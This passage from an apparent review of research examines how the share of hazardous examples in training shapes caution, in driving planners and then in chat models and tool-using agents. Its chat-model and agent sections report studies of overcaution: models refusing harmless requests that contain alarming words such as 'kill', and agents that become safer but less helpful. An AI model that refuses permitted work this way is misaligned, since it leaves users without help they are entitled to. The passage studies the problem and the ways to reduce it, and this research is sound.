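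Their other variants support this. When they combined the hardest bucket with the easiest, the planner collided, left the road or left its route in 2.94% of stretches, compared with 3.10% for the hardest bucket alone and 3.28% for random data. That planner had twice as much data as the others, but this is unlikely to explain the gain, because a tenfold increase in random data had made no difference. A planner trained on only the hardest 1% collided a little less often than the one trained on random data, but its overall failure rate was higher, at 3.66%.

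The lost progress is harder to interpret, because a planner that leaves its route also covers less of it. A further test gives better evidence of extra caution. It used crowded stretches where at least eight other vehicles could be made to react to the planner. The planner trained with 57% hard examples collided in 1.16% of these stretches, and the one trained with random data in 1.47%. The first planner also covered only 75.5% of the expert's distance, compared with 84.6% for the second. Poor steering can't explain this difference, because the first planner left the road and its route less often. It may have given way to drivers who would have let it go first, although Bronstein and colleagues say the difference needs more investigation.

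An imitator could pick up such caution from the way the researchers selected its data. The difficulty model scores a whole ten-second stretch, including what the other road users did later. If a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, stretches where she then steps into the road will tend to score higher than ones where she stays put. Oversampling high-scoring stretches would therefore make braking a more common response to a waiting pedestrian in the training data than it is on the street. The planner would copy that frequency even though nobody had penalised it for a collision.

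### When correcting the sampling made driving worse

Importance weights should remove this distortion, and in theory a fully corrected learner ends up with the right policy for the natural hazard rate. Bronstein and colleagues tested the correction in their appendix. Every 1,000 training steps, they calculated the planner's average loss in each bucket and set

probability of sampling a bucket ∝ e^(γ × average loss in the bucket)

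They then corrected the loss on each sampled example with the importance weights from prioritized replay, calculated for each of the ten buckets instead of each experience. At γ = 1, at least 75% of the examples soon came from the hardest bucket.

The table includes a rough estimate of how much that bucket influenced training after weighting. The estimate assumes that the hardest bucket supplies exactly 75% of the examples and that the other nine share the rest equally.

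| Sampling | Influence of the hardest bucket | Stretches with a collision | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampled, no correction (β = 0) | 75% | 1.06% | 81.2% |
| Oversampled, half correction (β = 0.5) | 37% | 1.47% | 82.6% |
| Oversampled, full correction (β = 1) | 10% | 1.99% | 82.3% |
| Random 10%, for comparison | 10% | 1.50% | 81.1% |

The uncorrected planner had the lowest collision rate of any variant in the study and made as much progress as the planner with random data. Full correction nearly doubled its collision rate. With milder oversampling (γ = 0.1), the three ranked in the same order, with collision rates of 1.32%, 1.39% and 1.63%.

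Bronstein and colleagues did not test why this happened, so these explanations are interpretations. One possibility is that the weights restored the wrong objective. They make the planner minimise average imitation loss over natural driving, but the test counts collisions. Drifting half a metre from the expert's path can add as much to the loss on an empty road as beside a cyclist. Uneventful stretches make up most natural driving, so they dominate the average. Oversampling hard stretches may have acted as a crude substitute for the missing collision penalty.

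Limited capacity would have a similar effect. If the network can't imitate the expert equally well everywhere, the weighting determines where it makes its mistakes, and mistakes on an empty road seldom cause a crash.

Neither explanation accounts for the difference between full correction and random sampling. Both are meant to minimize the same average loss, yet the fully corrected planner collided in 1.99% of stretches and the randomly sampled one in 1.50%. The variance of the weights may be responsible. With the sampling assumed in the table, an example from the hardest bucket has a weight of 0.13 and any other example a weight of 3.6. A quarter of the examples in a batch then carry 90% of the influence, so the batch is only about as informative as an evenly weighted one 31% of its size.

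The result also differs from what Byrd and Lipton found in image classifiers, where importance weights gradually lost their effect. Here the weights still had an effect, since the corrected planners drove differently from the uncorrected one.

Another set of variants, which used *distributionally robust optimization*, complicates the pattern. This method trains a learner for an unfavourable mix of situations instead of the natural one, and a setting ρ limits how far the two mixes may differ. Bronstein and colleagues combined it with mild oversampling and full correction. At ρ = 0.05, the planner collided in 1.16% of stretches and had the lowest overall failure rate in the study, 2.83%. The collision rate was 1.49% at ρ = 0.25 and 1.65% at ρ = 1, the latter about the same as without the robust term. With strong oversampling and full correction, the collision rates at the same three settings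 were 1.58%, 1.65% and 2.33%.

Full importance weighting therefore doesn't always lead to bad driving, and a small adjustment towards the harder cases may be enough to make it work. Oddly, though, a very small ρ helped a lot while a larger one helped little. The researchers compared 15 adaptive variants, some with only four random starting points, so the 1.16% may be partly due to luck.

### How much danger to add

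Bronstein and colleagues could resample only hazards that the fleet had encountered. A more recent paper, *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, November 2026), describes a system that creates new hazards by reconstructing a recorded street scene in 3D and inserting a vehicle on a collision course. The system keeps the scene only if it can find some combination of braking, accelerating and steering that would avoid a crash.

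They used these adversarial scenes to fine-tune three models, UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive, which plan a path directly from camera images. The share of training examples from the adversarial set was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Every run used the same number of examples, and the 0% version trained on computer renderings of the original scenes, so rendering can't explain the differences.

The researchers tested the models in two ways. In the *open-loop* test, a model plans three seconds ahead from a recorded situation, and the researchers check whether the plan would hit anything. The model does not carry out the plan. In the *closed-loop* test, it drives through a simulated scene, and each action affects what it encounters next. The closed-loop score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a measure of safety and comfort.

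| Adversarial share | UniAD collisions | UniAD score | VAD collisions | VAD score | DiffusionDrive collisions | DiffusionDrive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.3% | 0.331 | 21.4% | 0.185 | 19.1% | 0.297 |
| 25% | 17.6% | 0.413 | 20.0% | 0.221 | 17.9% | 0.306 |
| 50% | 18.1% | 0.377 | 20.0% | 0.245 | 17.8% | 0.348 |
| 75% | 17.0% | 0.238 | 19.8% | 0.220 | 17.2% | 0.295 |
| 100% | 16.9% | 0.304 | 19.5% | 0.214 | 16.7% | 0.295 |

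The collision figures come from the open-loop test on adversarial scenes. All three models did best on this test at 100%, though about two thirds of the average improvement was already present at 25%. The closed-loop scores peaked at 25% for UniAD and at 50% for the other two. Averaged over the three models, the closed-loop score at 100% was the same as with no adversarial data.

The models did not become so timid that they stalled. At 100%, UniAD completed 54% of its routes, up from 46% with no adversarial data, and the other two models also completed slightly more of their routes than at 0%. But UniAD drove less smoothly and planned less safely. The share of its planning steps that met the comfort limits on acceleration and turning fell from 81% to 51%, and the share with a collision-free plan fell from 75% to 57%. It seems to have learned to make evasive manoeuvres in situations that did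 not call for them.

The best share of hazards may depend on how dangerous the test is. Xie and colleagues' generator found a workable hazard for 549 of the 700 training scenes, and they used original scenes for the rest. The "100%" set was therefore about 78% adversarial, close to the 79% in the adversarial test. The closed-loop test used reconstructions of original scenes, and the best training sets for it were about 20% to 40% adversarial. But this doesn't explain why open-loop collisions on the original test scenes were also lower at 100% than at 0% for all three models.

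The closed-loop evidence is limited to ten scenes and one training run for each model and hazard share. A single scene that went from complete failure to a perfect run would raise the score by 0.1, which is more than the largest gain in the table. The experiment therefore can't show whether 25% is better than 50%, though it does give reason to doubt that more hazards always help.

Xie and colleagues also tested the models on hazards from two other generators. Collisions mostly fell, but unevenly. On one of these sets, UniAD's collision rate dropped from 21.3% to 19.3% at a share of 75%, then returned to 21.3% at 100%. Some of what a model learns from artificial hazards may be specific to the generator that made them.

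### Hazards that no driver could survive

A generator designed only to cause crashes will sometimes produce one that nobody could avoid. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) argued in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* that such a scene is useless for testing or training a planner. After creating a collision, their method searches for a path that would have avoided it and sets the scene aside if it finds none.

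*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, June 2026) argues that unsolvable hazards make a reinforcement learner too cautious. If the car crashes whether it brakes, swerves or accelerates, the learner gets the same large penalty for all three, so it learns nothing about which response is better. The penalty still lowers its value estimates for whatever led up to the crash, including the decision to set off.

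Suppose a car hits the junction robot on 4% of its training crossings, whatever the robot does after leaving the kerb. If the penalty for being hit is 1,000, each crossing carries an unavoidable expected loss of 40. The penalty for waiting is 1, so the robot should never cross. Even if cars hit it on only 0.1% of crossings, the unavoidable loss would equal the penalty for waiting.

To test the remedy, Mei and colleagues used a traffic-prediction model to generate dangerous paths for one nearby car. A rule-based expert that knew every vehicle's future position then tried to drive through each scene. A scene counted as solvable if the expert completed at least 85% of the route without a collision. Fine-tuning the model to prefer solvable scenes cut the unsolvable share from about 4% to 0.1%. The hazards stayed just as close, with the smallest time to collision in a scene averaging 0.58 seconds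 both before and after fine-tuning.

They then trained driving policies by reinforcement learning on 382 recorded traffic scenes and tested them on 98 others, with and without added attacks.

| Training scenes | Crashes, normal traffic | Route completed, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
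| With attacks, some unsolvable | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| With solvable attacks | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| With solvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

Training on solvable attacks gave better results than training on unfiltered ones in every column, as expected from the argument. But the gains are between one and three percentage points, and the error ranges overlap. The policy trained on unfiltered attacks also completed more of its routes than the one trained without attacks, so a 4% share of unsolvable attacks evidently did not make the policy timid in general in this setting. A stronger test would compare generators whose shares of unsolvable attacks differ much more.

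The version in the last row adds a separate network that estimates the current policy's probability of failure in each scene, and training samples scenes in proportion to that probability. The probability of creating a new attack at the start of an episode also rises steadily, from zero to 90% by the halfway point of training. The policy still completed more of its routes than any other. So frequent hazards and a heavy collision penalty don't necessarily make a reinforcement learner timid, at least when it can survive the hazards and they are introduced gradually.

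Choosing scenes by a fixed measure of complexity and risk worked less well. Compared with picking solvable attacks at random, it left crashes in normal traffic almost unchanged, at 14.7%, and lowered route completion from 77.8% to 74.5%. A scene that is hard at the start of training can become easy later, but a fixed ranking does not reflect that change.

"Solvable" is also a generous label in these experiments, because Mei and colleagues' expert knew exactly where every other car would go, which no real driver does. A hazard that only such an expert could survive may be effectively unsolvable for an ordinary policy, which could then learn the same thing about setting off as it would from a truly unsolvable hazard.

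### Policies that learn to stop

Solvable hazards may still teach a driving policy to stop. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated scenes that a car could physically survive but that defeated an existing policy. They then fine-tuned the policy on those scenes, separately for each of eight traffic situations, such as an unprotected left turn. On routes held back for testing, the policy's average collision rate fell from 85% to 7%.

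In an appendix, they warn that fine-tuning for too long can lead to a "degenerate stopping strategy". To avoid this, they save the policy at intervals and choose the version with the fewest collisions among those that complete more than 30% of the route. The attacks usually come after that point, so a policy that parks before the danger doesn't qualify. A policy that parked just after the threshold would qualify, but the selected policies probably drove farther, because their overall score, which includes route completion, rose from 0.53 to 0.90.

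The training procedure strongly encouraged stopping. Almost every scene contained an attack. Ruan and colleagues also stored up to 200 collision experiences separately from up to 20,000 others, and drew 20% of each batch from the collision store. When both stores were full, the learner replayed each collision experience about 25 times as often as any other.

The policy's limited inputs may have added to the problem. It received only the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its rate of turning, and whether a vehicle was in front, so a car approaching from the side produced the same inputs as an empty junction. In theory, a high training hazard rate changes behaviour most when the learner can't distinguish danger from safety, and this policy often couldn't. Ruan and colleagues do not report how often stopping occurred or which of these causes mattered, so this is only a plausible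 explanation.

Planners can also freeze without any extra hazards in training. In *Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data*, Stoll, Mazzola and colleagues (2023) trained a planner at Bosch to drive through roundabouts. For comparison, they trained the same network on nuScenes, a public collection of ordinary recorded driving. In the roundabout simulation, the comparison planners sometimes stopped for crossing traffic, or for no visible reason, and never set off again. Stoll and colleagues suspect that these planners had learned to repeat their last action. In recorded driving, a stopped car is usually still stopped a moment later, so an imitator can do well on its training data by staying stopped. A high freezing rate therefore doesn't prove that a planner trained on too many hazards.

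### Removing a single scenario

The Bosch planner learned by behaviour cloning from about 3,000 simulated sequences driven by a simple rule-based expert. Engineers chose seven kinds of scenario and made the difficult ones far more common than they are in recorded traffic. In one, a vehicle blocks the lane for no apparent reason and the planner has to stop behind it.

When Stoll and colleagues removed the blocked-lane scenario from the training data, the planner's collision rate in that scenario rose from 14% to 70%. It also drove off the road in 25% of runs, up from 13%. In random traffic with parked cars, collisions rose from 7% to 11%. The training data still included slowing down behind another vehicle, restoring a safe gap, and stopping again after a queue had moved forward, but practice with these related hazards was not enough to teach the planner to stop for a blocked lane.

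Leaving out a different scenario, approaching the roundabout behind another car, lowered the planner's success rate in that situation only from 100% to 98%. This was probably because keeping a safe distance was enough, and the planner could learn that from other examples. Two training sets with the same overall hazard rate could therefore produce very different planners, depending on whether they include each kind of hazard or a close substitute for it.

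Road tests showed that simulated training can also lack harmless objects. The planner had trouble when its sensors picked up vehicles in a nearby car park, which had not happened in simulation. Stoll and colleagues solved this by scattering stationary vehicles beside the simulated roads. Similarly, the training data for Radwan and colleagues' crossing robot included too few slowing cars. After several rounds of such fixes, the Bosch planner completed about nine in ten drives through real roundabouts with staged traffic, without a separate safety system or human intervention.

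### A separate mode for dangerous scenes

Most of these experiments use one policy for both routine traffic and emergencies, so extra training on emergencies can make routine driving worse. The same conflict can arise without a neural network. Rempe and colleagues used the collisions they generated to tune the settings of a rule-based planner, and settings that suit a near-collision may be needlessly cautious on a quiet road.

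Engineers could instead give a planner a separate mode for dangerous scenes and leave its ordinary driving unchanged. He et al. reduced failures on simulated robot tasks by switching between policies in this way.

The planner then needs a detector to decide when to switch. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 is dangerous, and the detector flags 90% of the dangerous scenes and 5% of the harmless ones. The cautious mode would be active in about 5% of scenes, and 98% of those would be harmless. This is still much better than driving cautiously all the time, but the detector would leave a tenth of the dangerous scenes to a policy with little training on them. Like the fear model of Lipton and colleagues, the detector will also exaggerate ambiguous risks if half its training examples are dangerous. The separate mode was meant to avoid this problem, but engineers would still have to correct the detector's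 estimates before choosing the risk at which the planner switches.

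## Experiments on language models and tool-using agents

For a chat model, a hazard is a harmful request, such as one for help with a burglary. Giving useful help leads to the loss, and refusing is the cautious action. Developers start with a *base model*, trained to predict text on a large body of writing, and then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller set of requests with example answers. The training hazard rate is the share of harmful requests in the fine-tuning set. In most of these experiments the model learns by imitating the answers, so training includes no penalty reflecting how bad a loss would be. The planner that Bronstein and colleagues trained learned the same way.

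### Adding refusals to ordinary instructions

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public training set. To make the safety examples, they collected questions that people had used to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot, reworded them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, most of them refusals. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on each mixture.

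With no safety examples in its training data, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 instructions in a malicious set. Including 100 safety examples, 0.5% of the data, lowered the harm scores that a separate model gave the answers on a scale from 0 to 4. With 500 to 1,000 examples, or roughly 2% to 5%, harm fell substantially. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

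Training on the largest number of safety examples also made the model over-cautious. Bianchi and colleagues tested each version on 50 harmless requests from XSTest that were written to resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. The version with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of its training data, gave over-cautious answers to more than half of these requests.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports a similar pattern in Meta's own models. As Meta mixed in more safety data, average safety scores rose, the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared, and helpfulness scores stayed roughly level. False refusals became more common, but even with all of the safety data included, they affected only about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's helpfulness test. They were far more common on a set of borderline prompts, where the model sometimes refused harmless requests that contained words such as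 "bomb".

An over-refusal rate therefore depends heavily on which harmless requests are in the test. If 1% of real requests resembled those in XSTest and a model refused half of them, users would get a false refusal about once every 200 requests. A pest controller who often asks about killing pests would get many more.

The right share of safety data also seems to depend on the model's size. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that its model with 8 billion parameters needed a higher proportion of safety data than the one with 70 billion to be comparably safe. Limiting both harmful answers and false refusals was also harder in the smaller models.

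### Choosing which refusals to add

If a small share of safety data produces most of the safety benefit, which examples are used might matter as much as how many. In *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested this with the safety data that Bianchi and colleagues had released. They sorted the examples into four kinds, by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. They then added 50 examples of one kind at a time to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and found that refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

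They then compared random selection with several methods that picked only such refusals. One method drew equally from each category of harm, such as theft or hate speech. The table gives its results for Llama 2 7B. Harm scores run from 0 to 4, and the attack columns give the share of adversarially worded prompts that produced an unsafe answer.

| Safety examples added | Harm, random | Harm, selected | Attacks, random | Attacks, selected |
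|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With no safety examples, the harm score was 2.37. Selecting the examples helped most at around 150, where it helped about as much as adding 55 randomly chosen ones. By 500 examples, selection and random choice performed almost equally well. In this range, the number of refusal examples mattered more than how they were chosen, although better selection gave some of the benefit with fewer examples. Using fewer is useful because over-refusal on XSTest rose with the number of examples under both methods.

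The paper's headline result is a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% extra data. That reduction matches a score of 1.39 from a different selection method, which ranks refusals by their similarity to known examples of each harm. But that method added 100 examples to 20,000, which is 0.5% extra data, not 0.05%. The score also came from a single training run, and the same method did slightly worse with 150 examples, at 1.44, so chance probably contributed.

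Sorting the data also showed that some of the safety examples refused harmless requests. One request was to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, and the example response began with "No" and warned that robbery is a serious crime. A model trained on such answers learns to over-refuse, and adding more of the same data gives it more mistaken refusals to imitate.

### How a word becomes a trigger

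Over-refusal can also arise when every example is correct. The word "kill" might appear in 5 of the 20,000 ordinary instructions and in a tenth of the safety examples, which all end in refusal. With 100 safety examples, 10 of the 15 requests containing the word would end in refusal. With 500 safety examples, the count would be 50 of 55, and with 2,000 it would be 200 of 205. In that last case, a model that refuses whenever it reads "kill" would be right on 98% of these training requests. It would be wrong much more often in use, where many people who type the word are asking about weeds or frozen computer programs.

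Dividing the odds by a constant, as Saerens and colleagues do, could correct for the extra harmful requests only if the word appeared in the ordinary instructions about as often as it does in harmless requests in real use. If it appears there too rarely, the model learns the wrong likelihood ratio for the word, and changing the overall share of harmful requests doesn't fix that.

A model could avoid the mistake by reading the rest of the sentence. But a rule based on the word alone fits nearly all the training data, so training does little to favor the better rule. Similarly, the agents that Shah and colleagues trained on short episodes almost never saw a board without monsters, and they kept collecting shields. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their own result had a similar cause, because their training data had too few examples like those in XSTest.

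Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the link between words and refusals. They began with 256 harmful requests, each containing one of five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". In the baseline version of the training set, the answers explained why the request was harmful but contained no stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." In five other versions, they put a refusal sentence before the explanation only when the request contained one particular word, which changed about 51 answers in each. Every version used the same requests, so the hazard rate stayed the same.

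They then gave each model 50 harmless requests for each word. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave a proper answer.

| Word in the harmless request | No refusal sentences in training | Refusal sentences with this word | Refusal sentences with another word (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83.0% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42.0% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
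| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

For four of the words, the model became less willing to answer only when the refusal sentences had accompanied that word in training. For "money", the model answered fewer requests whichever word had the refusals. The result for "kill" is weak on its own, because six percentage points is only three requests out of 50. But when Kim and Kim repeated the experiment with three other models, the refusal sentence always lowered the answer rate for its own word, by as much as 28 points.

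### Reasons without the refusal sentence

The same study shows that the wording of answers can change the effect of the hazard rate. In the main experiment, Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, so one example in five was a hazard. The answers to the harmful requests contained a refusal sentence, a reason or both. Answers with only a reason still did not provide the help requested. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained only on reasons replied that it was illegal and dangerous, but it gave instructions for blowing up a balloon. The model trained on both parts apologised and declined the balloon request.

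They also repeated the training with up to 2,048 harmful requests. If the number of ordinary instructions stayed at 1,024, the share of harmful requests rose from 20% to 67%. The table gives the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that two of the models answered properly.

| Harmful requests in training | Llama, refusal only | Llama, refusal and reason | Llama, reason only | Qwen, refusal only | Qwen, refusal and reason | Qwen, reason only |
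|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% | 31% | 37% | 65% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% | 28% | 39% | 66% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% | 24% | 36% | 55% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% | 20% | 34% | 54% |

Including eight times as many harmful requests in training cut Llama's proper answers by two thirds when the training answers were bare refusals. When the training answers gave reasons, the same increase had almost no effect on Llama and a moderate effect on Qwen. A designer who knew only the hazard rate could not have predicted either result.

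The additional refusals also did little to improve safety. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, none of the versions in the table complied with more than 3%. On a second set, Llama trained on 256 reasons complied with 6%, compared with 2% for the version trained on both parts. The difference is small in absolute terms, but a developer who worries mainly about rare and serious misuse might not accept it. On four sets of prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, the two versions of Llama were about equally safe.

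A fixed opening seems to cause much of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons, Llama's proper answers on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase contains no refusal. Using fifteen differently worded refusals gave 55% proper answers, compared with 39% for a single repeated one. Moving the refusal from the start of the answer to the end raised the figure from 39% to 60%.

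A likely explanation is that a stock opening forces the model to choose the kind of answer with its first word. It can choose by matching the request to the training examples that had the opening, and a single alarming word may be enough for a match. Measurements of which words most affected the start of the answer support this. Across 79 harmless requests, the most influential words merely sounded risky in 48 cases for the model trained on both parts, and in none for the model trained on reasons.

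More specific reasons worked even better. A model trained on answers that named the act, such as counterfeiting money, answered properly 80% of the time on XSTest, compared with 66% when the training answers referred only to "this kind of behavior". A specific reason ties the model's caution to what the person wants to do, rather than to how bad the request sounds.

These results do not necessarily contradict the finding by Pham and colleagues that refusals were the most effective safety examples. Their study selected examples by how much they reduced harm, and the refusals in its data usually came with an explanation. Refusals can quickly teach a model to decline harmful requests but also make it decline too many others.

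### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

A more direct remedy is to add the missing harmless cases to the training data. Engineers did this for the Bosch planner when they scattered parked cars beside its simulated roads. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did the same for language models, with about 16,000 requests that sound harmful but aren't.

One language model wrote each request, which was meant to sound as dangerous as possible while being harmless. A second model judged whether the request was actually unsafe, and the first used its comments to try again. The researchers then gave the request to several other models and kept it only if at least one refused. A final check confirmed that the request was harmless. The example answers describe the innocent reading of the request, help with it, and explain which other reading would be a problem.

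Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 of the new ones. They used two sources of general data. Tulu-3 is a broad mixture for chat models, and OpenThoughts consists of long worked solutions for models that reason before answering. The table gives results for Llama-3 8B. The first two columns of results show how often the model responded safely to harmful requests, and the last two show how often it responded usefully to harmless ones.

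| Training data | Safe, AdvBench | Safe, StrongREJECT | Useful, OR-Bench | Useful, FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 | 100% | 99.4% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Tulu-3 and look-alikes | 100% | 99.7% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| OpenThoughts | 17.1% | 38.3% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| OpenThoughts and look-alikes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The harmless look-alikes greatly reduced over-refusal in the chat model without making it less safe. The rise from 57% to 99% probably overstates the benefit, since the test requests came from the same process as the training requests. On OR-Bench, an independent collection, the gain was 20 points.

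More surprisingly, the reasoning model apparently learned caution without training on more harmful requests. When trained on OpenThoughts alone, it complied with most harmful requests and refused almost nothing. The researchers then added 1,300 requests designed to be harmless to the training data, and the model responded safely to nearly every harmful request in the tests. The example answers may have taught it caution, because they explained what would be unsafe and withheld help with that part.

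However, a model could score close to 100% in all four columns without being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A partial answer that avoids anything harmful counts as safe when the request is harmful and as useful when it is harmless, so a model could score well by answering every alarming request in the same guarded way. Ruling this out would require counting full and partial answers separately.

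### Safe habits on unfamiliar tasks

An agent that uses tools can do harm while carrying out a harmless request. For example, it may delete important files when a user asks it to free up disk space. Refusing all such requests would make the agent useless, so it has to learn which steps need care and apply that care to tasks that were not in its training.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour is inherently harder to transfer to new tasks than competent behaviour. For example, a drone might have two possible destinations a few metres apart, behind a building that it must not fly over. Its routes to the two are nearly the same if it ignores the rule, but if it obeys, one may go round the left side of the building and the other round the right. A small change in the task then causes a large change in the safe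 behaviour, so an agent that has practised one safe route can't find the other by adjusting it slightly.

Their mathematical version uses a system whose state x changes at each step according to

next x = Ax + Bu + Dw

where u is the agent's action, w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The task is another matrix, Q, which sets how costly each kind of deviation is. A fixed matrix R sets the cost of acting. For every Q there is a best rule for choosing actions. The "unsafe" rule gives the lowest average cost under ordinary random disturbances, and the "safe" rule gives the lowest cost under the worst disturbance of a limited total size.

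The *Lipschitz constant* of each rule, Lip, is the greatest amount by which the rule can change per unit of change in the task. A high value means that the rule can change sharply between similar tasks, which generally makes it harder to learn from a limited number of them. Slutzky and colleagues prove, under several technical conditions, that

Lip(safe) ≥ a³ ÷ [‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(unsafe)

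Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which a deviation can carry over to the next step if the agent does nothing. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the extreme effects of A, B and R coincide.

If a, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the multiplier is 1/(6‖A‖). At ‖A‖ = 0.01, the safe rule can therefore change at least about 17 times as sharply as the unsafe one. At ‖A‖ = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.83, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe rule is harder to learn. In the researchers' simulations, the safe rule always changed more sharply, even where the theorem didn't guarantee it.

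The argument assumes that the agent has learned its training tasks perfectly from unlimited data, so its difficulty on new tasks doesn't come from seeing too few disturbances in the old ones. Raising the hazard rate in familiar tasks would not remove this difficulty, though a wider range of tasks might. Similarly, practice with other traffic hazards did not teach the Bosch planner to stop for a blocked lane.

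Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. One agent was a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that did tasks such as creating an account in customer-management software. Both of its teachers were GPT-5.2. The safe one had instructions, for example, to warn the user about invalid email addresses and not to save personal information without notice. The table gives the average imitation error, which measures how far the agent's actions were from the teacher's.

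| Agent and teacher | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, safe teacher | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Language model, unsafe teacher | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Drone, teacher avoids banned zones | 0.61 | 145 |
| Drone, teacher withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Drone, unsafe teacher | 0.33 | 25 |

On new tasks, the language model's error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and by 7% with the unsafe one. The drone's error rose steeply with every teacher, but ended up about six to eight times as high with the safe teachers as with the unsafe ones.

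The imitation errors may include warnings that the agent left out or reworded, so they don't measure how often it caused accidents. The agent received the task, the web pages and its earlier commands as input, but apparently not the teacher's safety rules, so it had to infer them from examples. A larger model that could read the rules might transfer them better. The experiment changed the teacher and kept the tasks the same, so it gives no direct evidence about how often an agent needs to encounter danger to learn caution.

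### Whether caution survives later training

Later training might undo an agent's learned caution. Agents in simple games forgot catastrophes they no longer encountered, and earlier studies of chat models found that further fine-tuning can erode refusals even when the new data is harmless. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected further training to have the same effect on LLM agents, but found that it mostly didn't.

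Plaut used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model plays the agent and another simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't specify the new dose. Before any additional training, the model Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the amount.

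All the open models that Plaut tested initially scored poorly on safety, because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. The models' developers had already given them safety training. That training may have focused on harmful requests in chat and so included few hazards of this kind, but Plaut did not test this explanation.

For the extra training, Plaut collected 3,888 attempts at the tasks from 27 models and had other models score each attempt for safety and helpfulness, from 0 to 3. He then used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which presents pairs of attempts at the same task and makes the agent more likely to produce the better one. Four models trained on safety, on helpfulness, or on both in various orders. Half the tasks served for training and the other half for testing. He measured how much of the safety gain survived as

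persistence = [safety after both − safety after helpfulness only] ÷ [safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only]

For example, three scores of 2.24, 1.4 and 2.4 would give a persistence of 0.84. In the actual results, persistence averaged 0.84 at both training strengths tested, with individual results ranging from 0.64 to 1.05. When the training order was reversed, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training.

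This differs from the forgetting in Pong, perhaps because of the training data. The Pong agent had stopped encountering the danger, whereas Plaut's agents trained for helpfulness on the same risky tasks as before, with only the criterion for preferring one attempt over another changed. Training on those preferences also put little direct pressure on safety, because helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated in the data. An agent that spent months on routine work with no risky tasks could lose more of its caution than these agents did.

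Plaut also suggests that the helpfulness training may have been too weak to change much. He considers this unlikely but has not ruled it out.

The agents stayed cautious but did not learn to act both safely and usefully. Across all the training schedules, safer models were less helpful, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. The training data included attempts that scored well on both measures, typically because the agent had used its tools to find a safe approach and then finished the job. Models trained on the average of the two scores still fell on the same line, but they had far fewer preference pairs to learn from, so this was not a strong test of whether DPO can teach both.

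### Letting agents quit

Caution can also change without any training. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the same 144 ToolEmu tasks with three different instructions. The first did not mention stopping. The second explicitly allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if, for example, it could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely.

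Permission alone raised the average safety score by 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 3. The explicit rule raised it by 0.40, while the average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. Results differed greatly between models, as these five show.

| Model | Safety, no mention of quitting | Safety, explicit rule | Helpfulness, no mention | Helpfulness, explicit rule | Tasks quit under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
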